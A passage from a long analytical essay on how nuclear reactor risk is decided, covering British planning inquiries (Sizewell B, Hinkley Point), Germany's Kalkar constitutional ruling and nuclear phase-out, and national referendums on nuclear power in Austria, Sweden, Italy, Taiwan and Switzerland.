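Objectors had to raise all the money for their own cases. The CEGB, which could draw on the income of a state utility, submitted 40 main statements of evidence, 233 additions to those statements and over 1,300 supporting documents. Four expert assessors helped Layfield test this evidence. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, an article published in *Energy Policy* during the hearings, described the inquiry as becoming something like a commission of investigation. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988), in *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry*, also stressed its investigatory methods, but saw them as an extension of the usual contest between opposing sides. These methods are relevant to the complaint about money because an inspector who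 investigates can pursue questions that objectors can't afford to.

### Layfield's judgement and its timing

Layfield recommended consent. He named two main disadvantages, the risk to health and the damage to the coast, but found the expected economic benefits "sufficient to justify the risks", according to a Lords debate on his report (Hansard, 1987). He was also confident that the station was "sufficiently safe to be tolerable".

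Because Layfield justified the risk by the benefit, his judgement depended partly on the price of coal, which roughly halved after the hearings. Lord Ezra, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, told the Lords that the reactor would produce electricity at 2.83 pence per kilowatt-hour. Electricity from coal would cost 3.80 pence on Layfield's prices but only 2.66 pence if prices at the time were projected forward, so a saving of 0.97 pence had become a loss of 0.17 pence. Ezra came from the coal industry, but the Cambridge energy economists who had advised Layfield also concluded that governments could no longer rely on nuclear power being cheaper.

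The energy secretary, Peter Walker, replied that he had tested much lower coal prices and Sizewell B was still the cheapest option. A minister later told Parliament that the station's estimated cost had risen from the £1.2 billion given to Layfield to £1.87 billion (Hansard, 1990). Some of the increase may be inflation. If the benefits were smaller than Layfield believed, there was less to justify the risk on his own reasoning.

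The Chernobyl accident also happened after the hearings had closed. Walker consulted the chief inspector of nuclear installations, who advised that the Soviet reactor was a different type and that British regulation and safety culture were better. Walker accepted this and put a copy of the advice in the Commons Library, according to Hansard (1987). The opposition's energy spokesman, Stanley Orme, thought the government should at least have recalled the inquiry. Reopening it might have taken months, but because it stayed closed, objectors could not cross-examine anyone about the most serious reactor accident in history.

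Layfield found that the public had too little information to understand how Britain regulated nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, starting with a document for the public, experts and Parliament to comment on. In January 1987 Simon Hughes, a Liberal MP, asked whether the government would wait for that consultation before deciding on Sizewell B. The minister declined to answer because Walker had a quasi-judicial role and could not discuss the report before his decision (Hansard, 1987).

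Walker gave consent on March 12. By December the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had licensed the site, but HSE was still promising its document for the new year (Hansard, 1987). HSE published it in February 1988, almost eleven months after the consent. Layfield, Walker and the inspectorate had therefore all approved Sizewell B before the public could read what HSE meant by a tolerable risk. Layfield was partly responsible, because he recommended consent in the same report that asked for the guidelines. The inquiry deserves credit for getting Britain's limits published, but it did not get the public's view of them before the decision.

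Layfield also asked the inspectorate and the CEGB to remove needless differences between their safety criteria. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1988) set a frequency of less than 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for any single accident with a large uncontrolled release, and less than 1 in a million for all such accidents together. The inspectorate explained that the change recognised the assessment procedure used for Sizewell B, which the inquiry had accepted as valid. The inquiry's approval of Sizewell B therefore helped shape the criteria for later reactors.

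### Barnes and the benchmark for new stations

The CEGB next proposed a similar reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Michael Barnes, also a barrister, held the inquiry in 1988 and 1989, and a consortium of local authorities argued against the station. HSE had by then produced its document on tolerable risk and gave evidence on it.

The government would not do the same. When Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked whether the energy secretary would submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination, a minister said no and pointed to HSE's evidence, as Hansard (1989) records. The energy department did send a witness, but only to clarify policy it had already announced. Objectors could ask HSE how it had chosen its limits, but HSE was the wrong body to ask why the country should tolerate that much risk for nuclear electricity.

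Barnes largely accepted HSE's account of the risks but proposed stricter limits. HSE's limit for any member of the public was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and Barnes wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE understood this as the maximum risk to any person at which he could accept Hinkley Point C, not as a limit for every industrial plant. It therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and in 1992 adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark that new nuclear stations should normally meet.

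Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE would use this only as a check for managers, because the average depends on which workers are counted. Suppose 400 radiation workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,000. Their average is well above Barnes's limit. If the company adds 600 office staff who face no risk, the average falls to:

(400 × 1/2,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 5,000

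The plant now meets the limit, although nobody is any safer.

The benchmark for risk to the public is the best evidence that an inquiry can change the level of risk itself. HSE consulted the public on its document and kept the benchmark at 1 in 10,000. After Barnes examined it, the benchmark for new nuclear stations fell to 1 in 100,000. But one of HSE's reasons was that new stations could broadly achieve this figure, so the industry probably had to change little. Barnes may also have reached the figure through his own judgement rather than because an objector exposed a flaw in HSE's case, so it is hard to say how much cross-examination contributed.

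The CEGB's planned reactor, Hinkley Point C, received consent in September 1990 but was never built. The station now under construction at the site has the same name but a different design.

### Unequal sides and unfinished evidence

The Bishop of Birmingham told the Lords that the Sizewell objectors had worked under "terrible constraints". They paid their own costs and did not have all the facts at the start, and the CEGB withheld some material as commercially confidential. Layfield still found their evidence impressive. Rodney Fordham, a former employee of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, gave expert evidence about the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. But gaps in the safety case limited what even capable witnesses could do. Layfield reported that the CEGB admitted its safety evidence was incomplete, partly because it was still developing its plans, and that the inspectorate's first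 evidence was disappointing.

Orme complained that the government had accepted a recommendation that the inspectorate license the station before the inquiry began. In February 1987, nearly two years after the hearings ended, the inspectorate still had neither a pre-construction safety report nor a basis for a licence, according to Hansard (1987). Its chief inspector told MPs that it was short of staff and had chosen to delay new projects to keep up its standards. That choice was sensible for safety, but it meant objectors at Sizewell had to question a design the regulator had not finished assessing.

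*Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, an article on the first year of hearings, found them objective and accurate but doubted that they allowed real public participation. It argued that the approach to safety review had limited examination of specific parts of the design and pushed objectors towards general issues that are largely insoluble. An objector can win an argument about a particular weld, which the company may then have to change, but is unlikely to win one about whether people can ever predict human error.

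By the time of the Hinkley inquiry, the government held that the inspectorate had already assessed the general safety features of this reactor type and reported on them in depth at Sizewell. Repeating all of that would have been wasteful. But an early finding about how likely an accident is can then prevent study of the damage it would do. In 1991 Ken Livingstone, a Labour MP, asked for any studies of the damage to property and land if Sizewell B's reactor vessel exploded. A minister replied in Hansard (1991) that there were none, because both inspectors had concluded that the risk of such an explosion was extremely remote.

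Objectors also found it hard to challenge national policy at an inquiry into one station. In 1982 the CEGB had announced a list of possible sites to follow Sizewell, with Hinkley Point as a "firm commitment", according to the anti-nuclear SCRAM Journal (1987). However, the CEGB opened its case at the inquiry by presenting Sizewell B as a single project. This mattered because each further station would add to the total risk and cost.

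The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987) doubted that Layfield's report had left out any reasonable objection, and contrasted the inquiry with France, where protesters got "very short shrift". Kay argued that the inquiry had reached the wrong conclusion. Both could be right, because an inquiry can hear every objection fairly and still reach a bad decision.

### An inspector who only advises

However well an inquiry is run, the inspector only advises and the minister decides. Critics note that ministers approved both stations, but both inspectors had recommended approval and may have been right, so the approvals alone don't show that the inquiries were a sham. Neither case tested whether a minister would accept an inspector's recommendation to refuse.

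Walker let both Houses debate Layfield's report before he decided, but said this should not set a precedent. Tony Benn, a former energy secretary, told him that Parliament should decide with a vote. There was no such debate after the Hinkley inquiry. The government published Barnes's report on the day it announced its consent, so the public first read his reasoning when it could no longer affect the result. In Hansard's *Hinkley Point C Inquiry*, a minister defended the timing as fair to everyone waiting for a prompt decision.

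### The Planning Act 2008 and the later stations

More than four years passed between the opening of the Sizewell B inquiry and the minister's consent. The Planning Act 2008 replaced such inquiries with a faster procedure for major infrastructure. Ministers first set out the national need for a type of project in a policy statement, which they lay before Parliament. Inspectors then have six months to examine each application. They rely mainly on written evidence, ask most of the questions at hearings themselves and allow cross-examination only where they think it necessary. The secretary of state makes the final decision.

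The Act partly answers the complaint that a local inquiry is a poor place to contest national policy, because people can now take their case to Parliament before any developer applies. Hansard's *National Policy Statement for Nuclear Energy Generation* (2025) records the Lords' debate on the latest nuclear policy statement in May 2025. But in a debate on a general statement, opponents cannot question the engineers who calculated a plant's accident risk.

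Planning inspectors don't do that work either. The 2011 policy statement on nuclear power told planning authorities to leave matters within the nuclear regulators' remit to them. Besides planning consent, a developer needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which must also give permission before nuclear construction starts. ONR reported that its assessors checked samples of the developer's work for Hinkley Point C and found no reason to refuse a licence, though they expected substantial further analysis before construction.

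Inspectors could not recommend consent for Sizewell C because the station had no assured long-term supply of drinking-quality water, according to *Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Stop Sizewell C. The government gave consent anyway in July 2022. Beyond Nuclear International's *No Three Mile Island in Suffolk* (2026) reports that local opponents complained the minister had overruled five independent experts. The disagreement was not about reactor safety, but the minister would have the same power if it were.

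A taskforce that the prime minister set up in 2025 wants to streamline planning further. *New nuclear a flawed fantasy* (2025), an article in the Town and Country Planning Association's journal, disputes the government's claim that "blockers" had held up Sizewell C, which did not yet have the finance to go ahead.

Opponents do have more to read than Layfield's objectors did. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, written for the reactor design used at both new stations, compares the calculated risks with HSE's numerical targets. Outsiders can also ask ONR for documents. David Lowry, a critic of the industry who sat on an advisory panel to the chief nuclear inspector, used a freedom of information request to get details of 415 safety issues still open at Hinkley Point C in 2020. Lowry (2021), in *Hinkley Point C new nuclear plant still has 415 key safety issues*, called many of them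 extremely important and asked whether the plant should have been approved with so much unfinished. At the Sizewell B inquiry, an objector with that list could have put the question to the regulator's witnesses in front of an inspector.

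## Requiring parliament to decide: Germany's Kalkar ruling

Tony Benn wanted Parliament to vote on Sizewell B, but British law did not require a vote. In West Germany, judges hearing a case about an experimental reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, thought their constitution required parliament to decide how the state licensed this new kind of reactor. They also thought parliament had not properly done so.

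The argument for requiring parliament to decide started from basic rights. A reactor exposes people nearby to a risk of death they have not agreed to, and the German constitution protects the right to life. On this view, only the elected legislature may put such a right at risk, because its members argue in public and voters can remove them. An agency may only apply the legislature's decision. Parliament can also weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the danger, which neither HSE nor the NRC had the authority to do.

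German constitutional law has a rule of this kind, called the essentiality doctrine. Parliament must itself make the decisions that matter most for basic rights, and it may not pass a statute that leaves them to officials. How much the statute has to settle depends on the subject and on how severely it affects people's rights.

### The farmer's case

In December 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for the Kalkar reactor, a prototype fast breeder called the SNR-300. Breeders make plutonium as new fuel. According to *Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers 1997), an abridged English translation of the ruling, the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected the claim.

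The appeals court for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia took it more seriously. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The same words applied to ordinary reactors and breeders. The judges feared that producing and recycling plutonium on a large scale would threaten public safety and civil liberties, and thought parliament had a duty to set more specific conditions for breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarises their view that the section, in so far as it allowed breeders, violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The judges referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

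### Why the court upheld the Act

The constitutional court upheld section 7 on August 8, 1978. It held that parliament need not make every important decision, because the constitution also gives political powers to the chancellor and the president. But it agreed that parliament must make the crucial decisions when the state regulates basic rights, including whether to allow nuclear power.

Parliament had made that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which the court read as covering breeders. It did not have to declare in the Act that it accepted the risks, because it was politically responsible for the consequences anyway. The court stressed that Kalkar was only a prototype. Parliament would not have to decide whether to use breeders on a large scale until the 1990s at the earliest.

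The remaining question was whether section 7 was precise enough. The court compared three phrases a safety law can use. If the law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials only need to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. The "state of the art" is more up to date but harder for officials and courts to establish. Section 7 went further and also referred to scientific knowledge.

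This makes the German standard demanding. Winter, a law professor who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, writes in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013) that the authority must refuse the licence if scientists call for a precaution that nobody can yet build. Winter adds that officials must consider dissenting scientific opinions and that an applicant who can't supply enough information loses.

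The court thought this open wording protected people better than fixed rules could, because the required precautions would change as knowledge grew. It called this "dynamic protection" of basic rights. The executive could assess and adjust safety measures better than parliament, so the Act "leaves it to the executive to determine" what kind and level of risk is acceptable. The executive still had to keep the probability of an accident as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower that probability had to be.

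The constitution might also oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if new developments cast doubt on it. But the judges would not predict whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, because no legal criteria existed for such a judgement.

### Residual risk

The constitutional court reasoned that demanding absolute safety from reactors would mean misjudging what people can know and ruling out almost any technology that the state licenses. It set the limit by "practical reason", which requires a serious accident to be practically impossible according to current science and technology. All citizens have to bear the residual risk.

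Roßnagel and Hentschel (2012), in *The legalities of a nuclear shutdown*, interpret this narrowly. In their reading, the court accepted only dangers that nobody has yet recognised, not any particular probability of damage, and a danger is no longer residual once somebody recognises it.

Practice was different. Winter reports that experts treated the worst imaginable accident, a core meltdown with a leaking containment, as residual risk because they put its likelihood below about 1 in a million per reactor-year. They had recognised this accident and estimated its frequency, and had decided that it was rare enough to ignore. Germany had 17 licensed reactors in 2011. If each ran for 32 years at that limit, the expected number of such accidents would be:

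17 × 32 × 1/1,000,000 = about 0.0005

That is a chance of roughly 1 in 1,800 over the life of the whole fleet. People would disagree about whether this is practically impossible if the accident could make a region uninhabitable, and the phrase "practical reason" doesn't settle the question.

British inspectors adopted the same figure for large releases, and the NRC proposed it in 1986. Of the three countries, only Germany's courts had asked whether parliament had to decide, but German experts still arrived at much the same figure. This suggests that the essentiality doctrine had little effect on the level of risk.

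Officials and judges later changed which dangers counted as residual risk. After Chernobyl, they accepted that a meltdown with a failed containment was more likely than they had assumed, and operators were allowed to release some radioactivity deliberately to keep the containment from exploding. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, ruled that terrorist attacks were not a residual risk and that plants needed precautions against them.

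The constitutional court returned to the subject in 2010, in a case about experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It held that a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be completely ruled out by the standards of current knowledge. Kersten's *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (2012) calls this standard ambivalent, because the court also accepts that knowledge based on experience is never certain. Kersten therefore sees assessing risk as a matter of political responsibility as well as science.

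### Did parliament decide anything?

Critics of the Kalkar ruling can accept that parliament decided to have nuclear power but deny that it decided how safe the plants should be. The law it passed referred officials to scientists on that question, and the court counted this as a decision by parliament. The court's own phrase, "practical reason", was no clearer, and Winter cites a 1981 critique by Herbert Sommer of its vagueness. On this account, Germany ended up close to the American arrangement for "adequate protection", although the German wording is stricter.

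Defenders of the ruling answer that any number in a statute would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to list equipment or methods of calculation in an Act, but a less convincing reason not to state a level of risk. Suppose parliament had set the limit at 1 in a million, and Chernobyl had then convinced experts that some plants exceeded it. The limit would not have been out of date, and parliament would have had to choose publicly between closing or improving the plants and accepting more risk. A better objection is that only specialists can make or check the calculations that show whether a plant meets the limit, so they would still have a large say in which plants passed.

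In 2021 the constitutional court demanded more of parliament on climate change than it had in Kalkar. It ruled that the legislature must set the total amounts of greenhouse gas that Germany may emit in given periods, and that the Bundestag, the elected chamber, could not merely approve figures proposed by the government. Emissions are easier to measure than the probability of a meltdown, which may justify the difference. But the ruling shows that parliament can set a numerical limit even when it needs scientists to explain what the limit means.

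The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene case. Benzene can cause leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, under a statute that required it to protect workers' health as far as "feasible". The Court struck down the new limit. Four of the five justices in the majority held that the agency first had to show that the old limit left a significant risk. Without that requirement, they thought, the statute might be unconstitutional because it would give the agency too much freedom.

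Those four justices left the agency to decide which risks were significant. They suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer clearly was not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance significant. The second risk is a million times the first, so the agency kept wide discretion. The fifth justice, William Rehnquist, argued that Congress had avoided the hard choice between workers' lives and the cost of saving them, and that this part of the statute was therefore invalid. The German judges who referred the Kalkar case had made much the same argument about breeder reactors, but neither country's highest court adopted it.

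### Wyhl and the limits of judicial review

A case over a plant planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, tested whether a plant's neighbours can rely on judges to check the executive when parliament lets it decide how much risk is acceptable. Protesters had occupied the site for nine months in 1975. An administrative court in Freiburg found that the steel vessel around the reactor core needed a concrete shell in case it burst. Higher courts overruled it for exaggerating the safety requirements, and the Federal Administrative Court gave the final judgment in December 1985.

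Courts have since cited Wyhl for the rule that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of risk with their own. One court did so in a 2008 letter to people challenging the Biblis plant. Their lawyers quote the letter in a brief published by IPPNW, an anti-nuclear doctors' organisation. Livestock farmers later challenged a licence to store nuclear fuel. The lower court dismissed their claim and held that the licensing authority alone was responsible for identifying and assessing the risk, according to the Federal Administrative Court's 2012 decision, reproduced by Omnilex (2012).

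Neighbours could still win in court if officials broke the procedural rules or overlooked a hazard. Courts cancelled several permits for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant because of procedural failures and neglected earthquake risks. These rulings achieved less than they seemed to, because the plant was already built and its owner threatened to claim compensation. Under a deal with the state government, the owner gave up the plant but could generate its share of electricity at other reactors it owned, which then ran for longer.

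In 1982 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that neighbours could not defeat a plant's licence by arguing that the country didn't need the plant. Once parliament had chosen nuclear power, opponents could dispute a plant's safety in court but not whether its benefits justified the remaining risk. This is consistent with leaving that choice to parliament, but it means that parliament judged the benefit of nuclear power in general and never the benefit of a particular plant.

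### What became of the reactor

German states license reactors under federal law, and a federal minister can give them instructions. After Chernobyl, states governed by the Social Democrats, sometimes with the Greens, demanded so much documentation from nuclear companies that approvals slowed. Opponents accused these states of using licensing to abandon nuclear power. The federal minister ordered the states to speed up.

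North Rhine-Westphalia was one of these states. Until Chernobyl, the Kalkar reactor had met every licensing requirement, according to Quimbee's case summary *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*. The state took its dispute with the federal government to the constitutional court, which ruled in May 1990 that such federal instructions did not violate the division of powers between the federation and the states. A state therefore could not refuse an instruction merely because it disagreed with federal nuclear policy.

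Despite the ruling, the reactor never received an operating licence, though its builders had finished it in 1985. Marth (1992), in *The Fast Breeder SNR 300 in the Ups and Downs of its History*, attributes this to the state's governing party, which had decided to give up nuclear energy. The project ended in March 1991, after costing about 7 billion marks, and the site is now an amusement park. Wyhl was never completed because its state government refused further permits in response to continuing protest.

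Elected state governments stopped both reactors after court challenges to them had failed. Opponents of nuclear power could call this democratic control, but it doesn't fit well with the essentiality doctrine, which gives the basic decision for or against nuclear power to the federal parliament, not to a state that administers the law.

### Parliament changes its mind

Parliament did revisit its decision, which is the best evidence for the Kalkar court's approach. In December 1978, four months after the ruling, the Bundestag's agenda included motions on the Kalkar reactor and a commission of inquiry (Deutscher Bundestag, *125. Sitzung*, 1978). The commission compared a future with breeder reactors and fuel reprocessing to one without them, and persuaded parliament to postpone choosing between them.

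Parliament later changed the law on existing reactors three times. In 2002 it banned new plants and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity equal to about 32 years of operation. In 2010, under a different government, it added allowances worth eight more years for older plants and 14 for newer ones. In 2011, after Fukushima, the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to withdraw the extension, close eight reactors permanently and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. (The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.)

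A government-appointed ethics commission had observed that Fukushima changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear power, not the risks themselves. Energy companies challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that parliament could use the accident as an occasion to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers".

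A regulator would find that much harder to justify. The NRC based its orders after Fukushima on what it had learned about hazards to American plants. Parliament can simply decide that it no longer wants to accept a risk it accepted before, which is reasonable if acceptability is partly a value judgement. It can also decide to accept more risk without new evidence, and it used the same power when it extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

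In practice, the government and the companies shaped much of what parliament approved. The 2002 and 2010 laws both enacted agreements the government had already negotiated with the four largest energy suppliers. In March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident, the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, months before the Bundestag voted. Winter notes that state elections were approaching and the governing parties feared heavy losses. Later that month, voters in Baden-Württemberg removed a strongly pro-nuclear state government. Members of parliament still had to vote publicly on the phase-out, but never did so on the 1 in a million figure.

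The constitutional court also required parliament to compensate companies for investments they had made in reliance on the extra operating years granted in 2010 and then withdrawn, though not for the loss of the years themselves. It found that the law unfairly prevented two of the companies from using up their 2002 allowances within their own groups. The court gave parliament until June 2018 to correct this. In September 2020 it ruled that parliament had still not done so, according to a note by the Deutscher Bundestag.

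## Putting reactor risk to a popular vote

Germans who disliked the Bundestag's decisions on nuclear power could only vote against a party at the next election, when they also had to weigh everything else it had done. Some people would rather bypass the representatives. They argue that if a reactor will put people at risk without each person's agreement, those people should at least get to vote on it directly.

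Supporters of referendums on reactor risk base their argument on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that will very probably help, because knowing the odds better doesn't give the surgeon the right to take the chance. Requiring permission from everyone near a reactor is impractical, since a single refusal would stop every plant, so supporters see a majority vote as the nearest workable substitute. The substitute is imperfect because people on the losing side haven't consented, and children, future generations and foreigners can't vote, though none of these groups has more say when a regulator or a parliament decides.

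### The national votes

| Vote | Question | Result | Turnout | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start up the finished Zwentendorf plant? | 50.5% no | 64% | Binding |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans? | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | 76% | Advisory |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three provisions that helped the state build plants? | 72–81% yes | 65% | Binding |
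| Lithuania, October 2008 | Keep the Ignalina plant running until a new one is ready? | 91% yes | 48% | None, as turnout was below 50% |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants? | 94% yes | 55% | Binding |
| Lithuania, October 2012 | Build a new plant? | 65% no | 53% | Advisory |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years? | 54% no | 45% | Binding |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | 58% yes | About 43% | Binding |
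| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors? | 59% yes | 55% | Binding |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Build a nuclear plant? | 71% yes | 64% | Binding |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant if the regulator finds it safe? | 74% yes | 30% | None, as too few people voted yes |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Use nuclear power to help the economy and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | 62% yes | 63% | Binding, but authorises no restart |

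Switzerland will hold the next vote. Its parliament decided in June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, and opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which the government has set for February 28, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

Some of these votes had effects that were not on the ballot. Italy's three questions in 1987 concerned the state's power to choose a site when local councils would not, payments to councils that accepted a plant, and the state utility's involvement in plants abroad. None was about closing a reactor, but Italian governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990.

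### Austria refuses a finished plant

Few Austrians objected when the government chose Zwentendorf, on the Danube, for the country's first nuclear plant. Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30 percent were indifferent. Opposition grew later in the decade, helped by a government information campaign that gave opponents press coverage and meetings to attend.

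By 1978 the unions, the employers and the governing Social Democrats wanted to start the reactor, while the conservative People's Party remained vague about its position, as Herbert Gottweis recounts in Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998). Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had rejected earlier calls for a referendum. In Bayer's account, he changed course once the two big parties could no longer agree on a joint decision in parliament, because a vote would spare the government sole responsibility. Austria's referendum therefore came more from party deadlock than from any belief that people should consent to risk.

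The campaign soon became a party contest too. Kreisky hinted that he might resign if voters rejected the plant, saying, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." According to the House of Austrian History's website (hdgoe.at), the People's Party turned against nuclear power overnight, and Kreisky's hint made its members campaign harder. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, describes the campaign as indirectly a confrontation between government and opposition. Voters rejected the plant by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million.

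Supporters of nuclear power have blamed the result on Kreisky's hint, which they think led conservatives who liked the plant to vote against the chancellor. The anti-nuclear website plage.at disputes this, citing a survey apparently from after 1978. In the survey, 51.4 percent of people certain to vote wanted the plant to open, and the plant's opponents were more likely to stay at home. Most of the opponents who stayed at home were Social Democrats who did not want to vote against their party. If the survey is right, party loyalty could have helped the plant as well as harmed it, and the margin was so small that either effect might have decided the result.

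Austrians did at least judge the plant and the government separately. Kreisky stayed on, and six months after the referendum the Social Democrats won 51 percent of the vote, their best result ever. Parliament had banned nuclear power in December 1978, but politicians went on arguing about the ban until Chernobyl. Bayer credits the parties' later behaviour, rather than the referendum, with making Austria firmly anti-nuclear.

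### Sweden chooses between three phase-outs

Sweden's Social Democrats agreed to a referendum within days of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the time of the vote Sweden had six reactors running and six more finished or under construction. The ballot offered three options:

1. Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity, jobs and welfare allows. The conservative Moderates backed this option.
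2. Do the same, but with more energy saving and public ownership of future large power stations. The Social Democrats and the Liberals backed it.
3. Open no more reactors, put stricter safety requirements on the six already running, and close them within ten years. The Centre Party and the Communists backed it.

No option on the ballot would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. The first two options allowed the same reactors, so the choice between them was more about ownership and party than danger. Together they won 58 percent of the vote, but counting them separately hid this majority because neither reached 40 percent.

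Even so, the ballot did offer a choice about risk. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and that under the first two options all 12 would run for 25 years:

Six reactors for 10 years: 60 × 1/10,000 = 0.6 percent

Twelve reactors for 25 years: 300 × 1/10,000 = 3 percent

On these invented but plausible figures, the third option carried about a fifth of the accident risk. The people who chose it didn't need to know either number to understand that running fewer reactors for less time would be safer.

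After the 1980 referendum, parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing Sweden's reactors. Sweden completed all 12 and closed two, at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. But parliament abandoned the deadline in 1997, allowed replacement reactors in 2010 and has since removed the limit on their number, all without another referendum. This was legal because the 1980 vote was only advisory. Someone who had accepted 12 reactors on the understanding that they would close could still fairly say they never agreed to these changes.

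### Taiwan votes four times

Taiwan's government has sometimes done nearly the opposite of what a referendum seemed to require. In 2018 voters repealed the legal deadline for closing every reactor. Two months later the economy minister ruled out extending or restarting any plant, partly because of "strong public objection", according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). In 2021 voters rejected a plan to finish and open a fourth plant. The last operating reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025.

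Three months later, 74 percent of voters backed restarting Maanshan, but the proposal failed. Under Taiwanese law the yes votes must outnumber the no votes and also equal at least a quarter of the electorate. Since only 29.5 percent of the electorate turned out, the share of them who needed to vote yes was:

25 ÷ 29.5 = about 85 percent

The rule prevents a keen minority from deciding for everyone, but it lets opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. The state utility continued preparing for a restart anyway and submitted its plan to the regulator in March 2026.

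In November 2026 nuclear power won with a smaller share of the vote, 62 percent, because turnout was more than twice as high. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the outcome partly to a 2025 change in the law that again allowed referendums on the same day as elections. The opposition Kuomintang proposed the question, which asked about using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" but did not mention accidents or waste.

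Voters also heard little about them during the campaign. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), barely saw the issue even in Kuomintang leaflets. Huang thought the party's own voters had driven the result, and that the party had wanted the referendum to bring them out for the local elections.

The government says it will respect the vote, but will restart reactors only if they are safe, there is a solution for the waste and there is "social consensus". It is hard to see what would meet the last condition if 7.4 million votes do not. Taiwanese law also forbids the government to reverse the policy for two years, according to 陳 (2026), in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*. Anti-nuclear groups answered that the result did not authorise developing nuclear power whatever the cost or risk. They have a point, since voters were not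 asked to approve that.

### Were voters judging the risk?

Party loyalty clearly affected these votes, but it affects parliaments at least as much. Swiss voters also seem to have made distinctions that party loyalty alone can't explain. On one day in 1990 they approved a ten-year ban on new plants and rejected a proposal to abandon nuclear power altogether, although much the same parties had supported both. In 2016 they refused to close old reactors early, and in 2017 they banned new ones. These results look like a considered view that existing plants are worth their risk and new ones are not, though cost could explain them just as well.

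Surveys of voters give only limited evidence of how they weighed the danger. The Swedish *Referendum study 1980* questioned people twice before the vote and again afterwards, mostly about nuclear power and other sources of energy. *The Prediction of Voting Behaviour in a Nuclear Energy Referendum* (Bowman, Fishbein and colleagues, 1978) studied 89 people facing an American ballot. Their attitudes to voting each way, together with what they thought friends, family and other important people wanted, predicted very accurately how they intended to vote. The second factor needn't involve any view about reactors, although relying on people one trusts is a reasonable way to handle a technical question.

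The campaign for Switzerland's 2027 vote shows why a referendum result is hard to interpret even when the question is clear. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), by the opponents' alliance Nein zu neuen AKW, calls new plants dangerous but devotes much of its case to their cost, the 20 years or more before they could supply electricity, and dependence on imported uranium. If the ban survives, nobody will be able to tell how many people found the risk intolerable and how many found the reactors too expensive. This needn't trouble supporters of referendums, because HSE's definition of tolerable risk also counts benefits, so someone who rejects a reactor as a bad bargain is still judging whether its risk is tolerable.

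Accidents have a more worrying influence on referendums. Italians voted in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and in 2011, three months after Fukushima, though neither accident had changed the reactors Italy might build. The 2011 ballot also included a question about legal privileges for the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, which gave his opponents another reason to turn out. But an accident can be evidence that experts have been overconfident, and the NRC also changed its requirements after Fukushima. Austrians voted against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima had happened.

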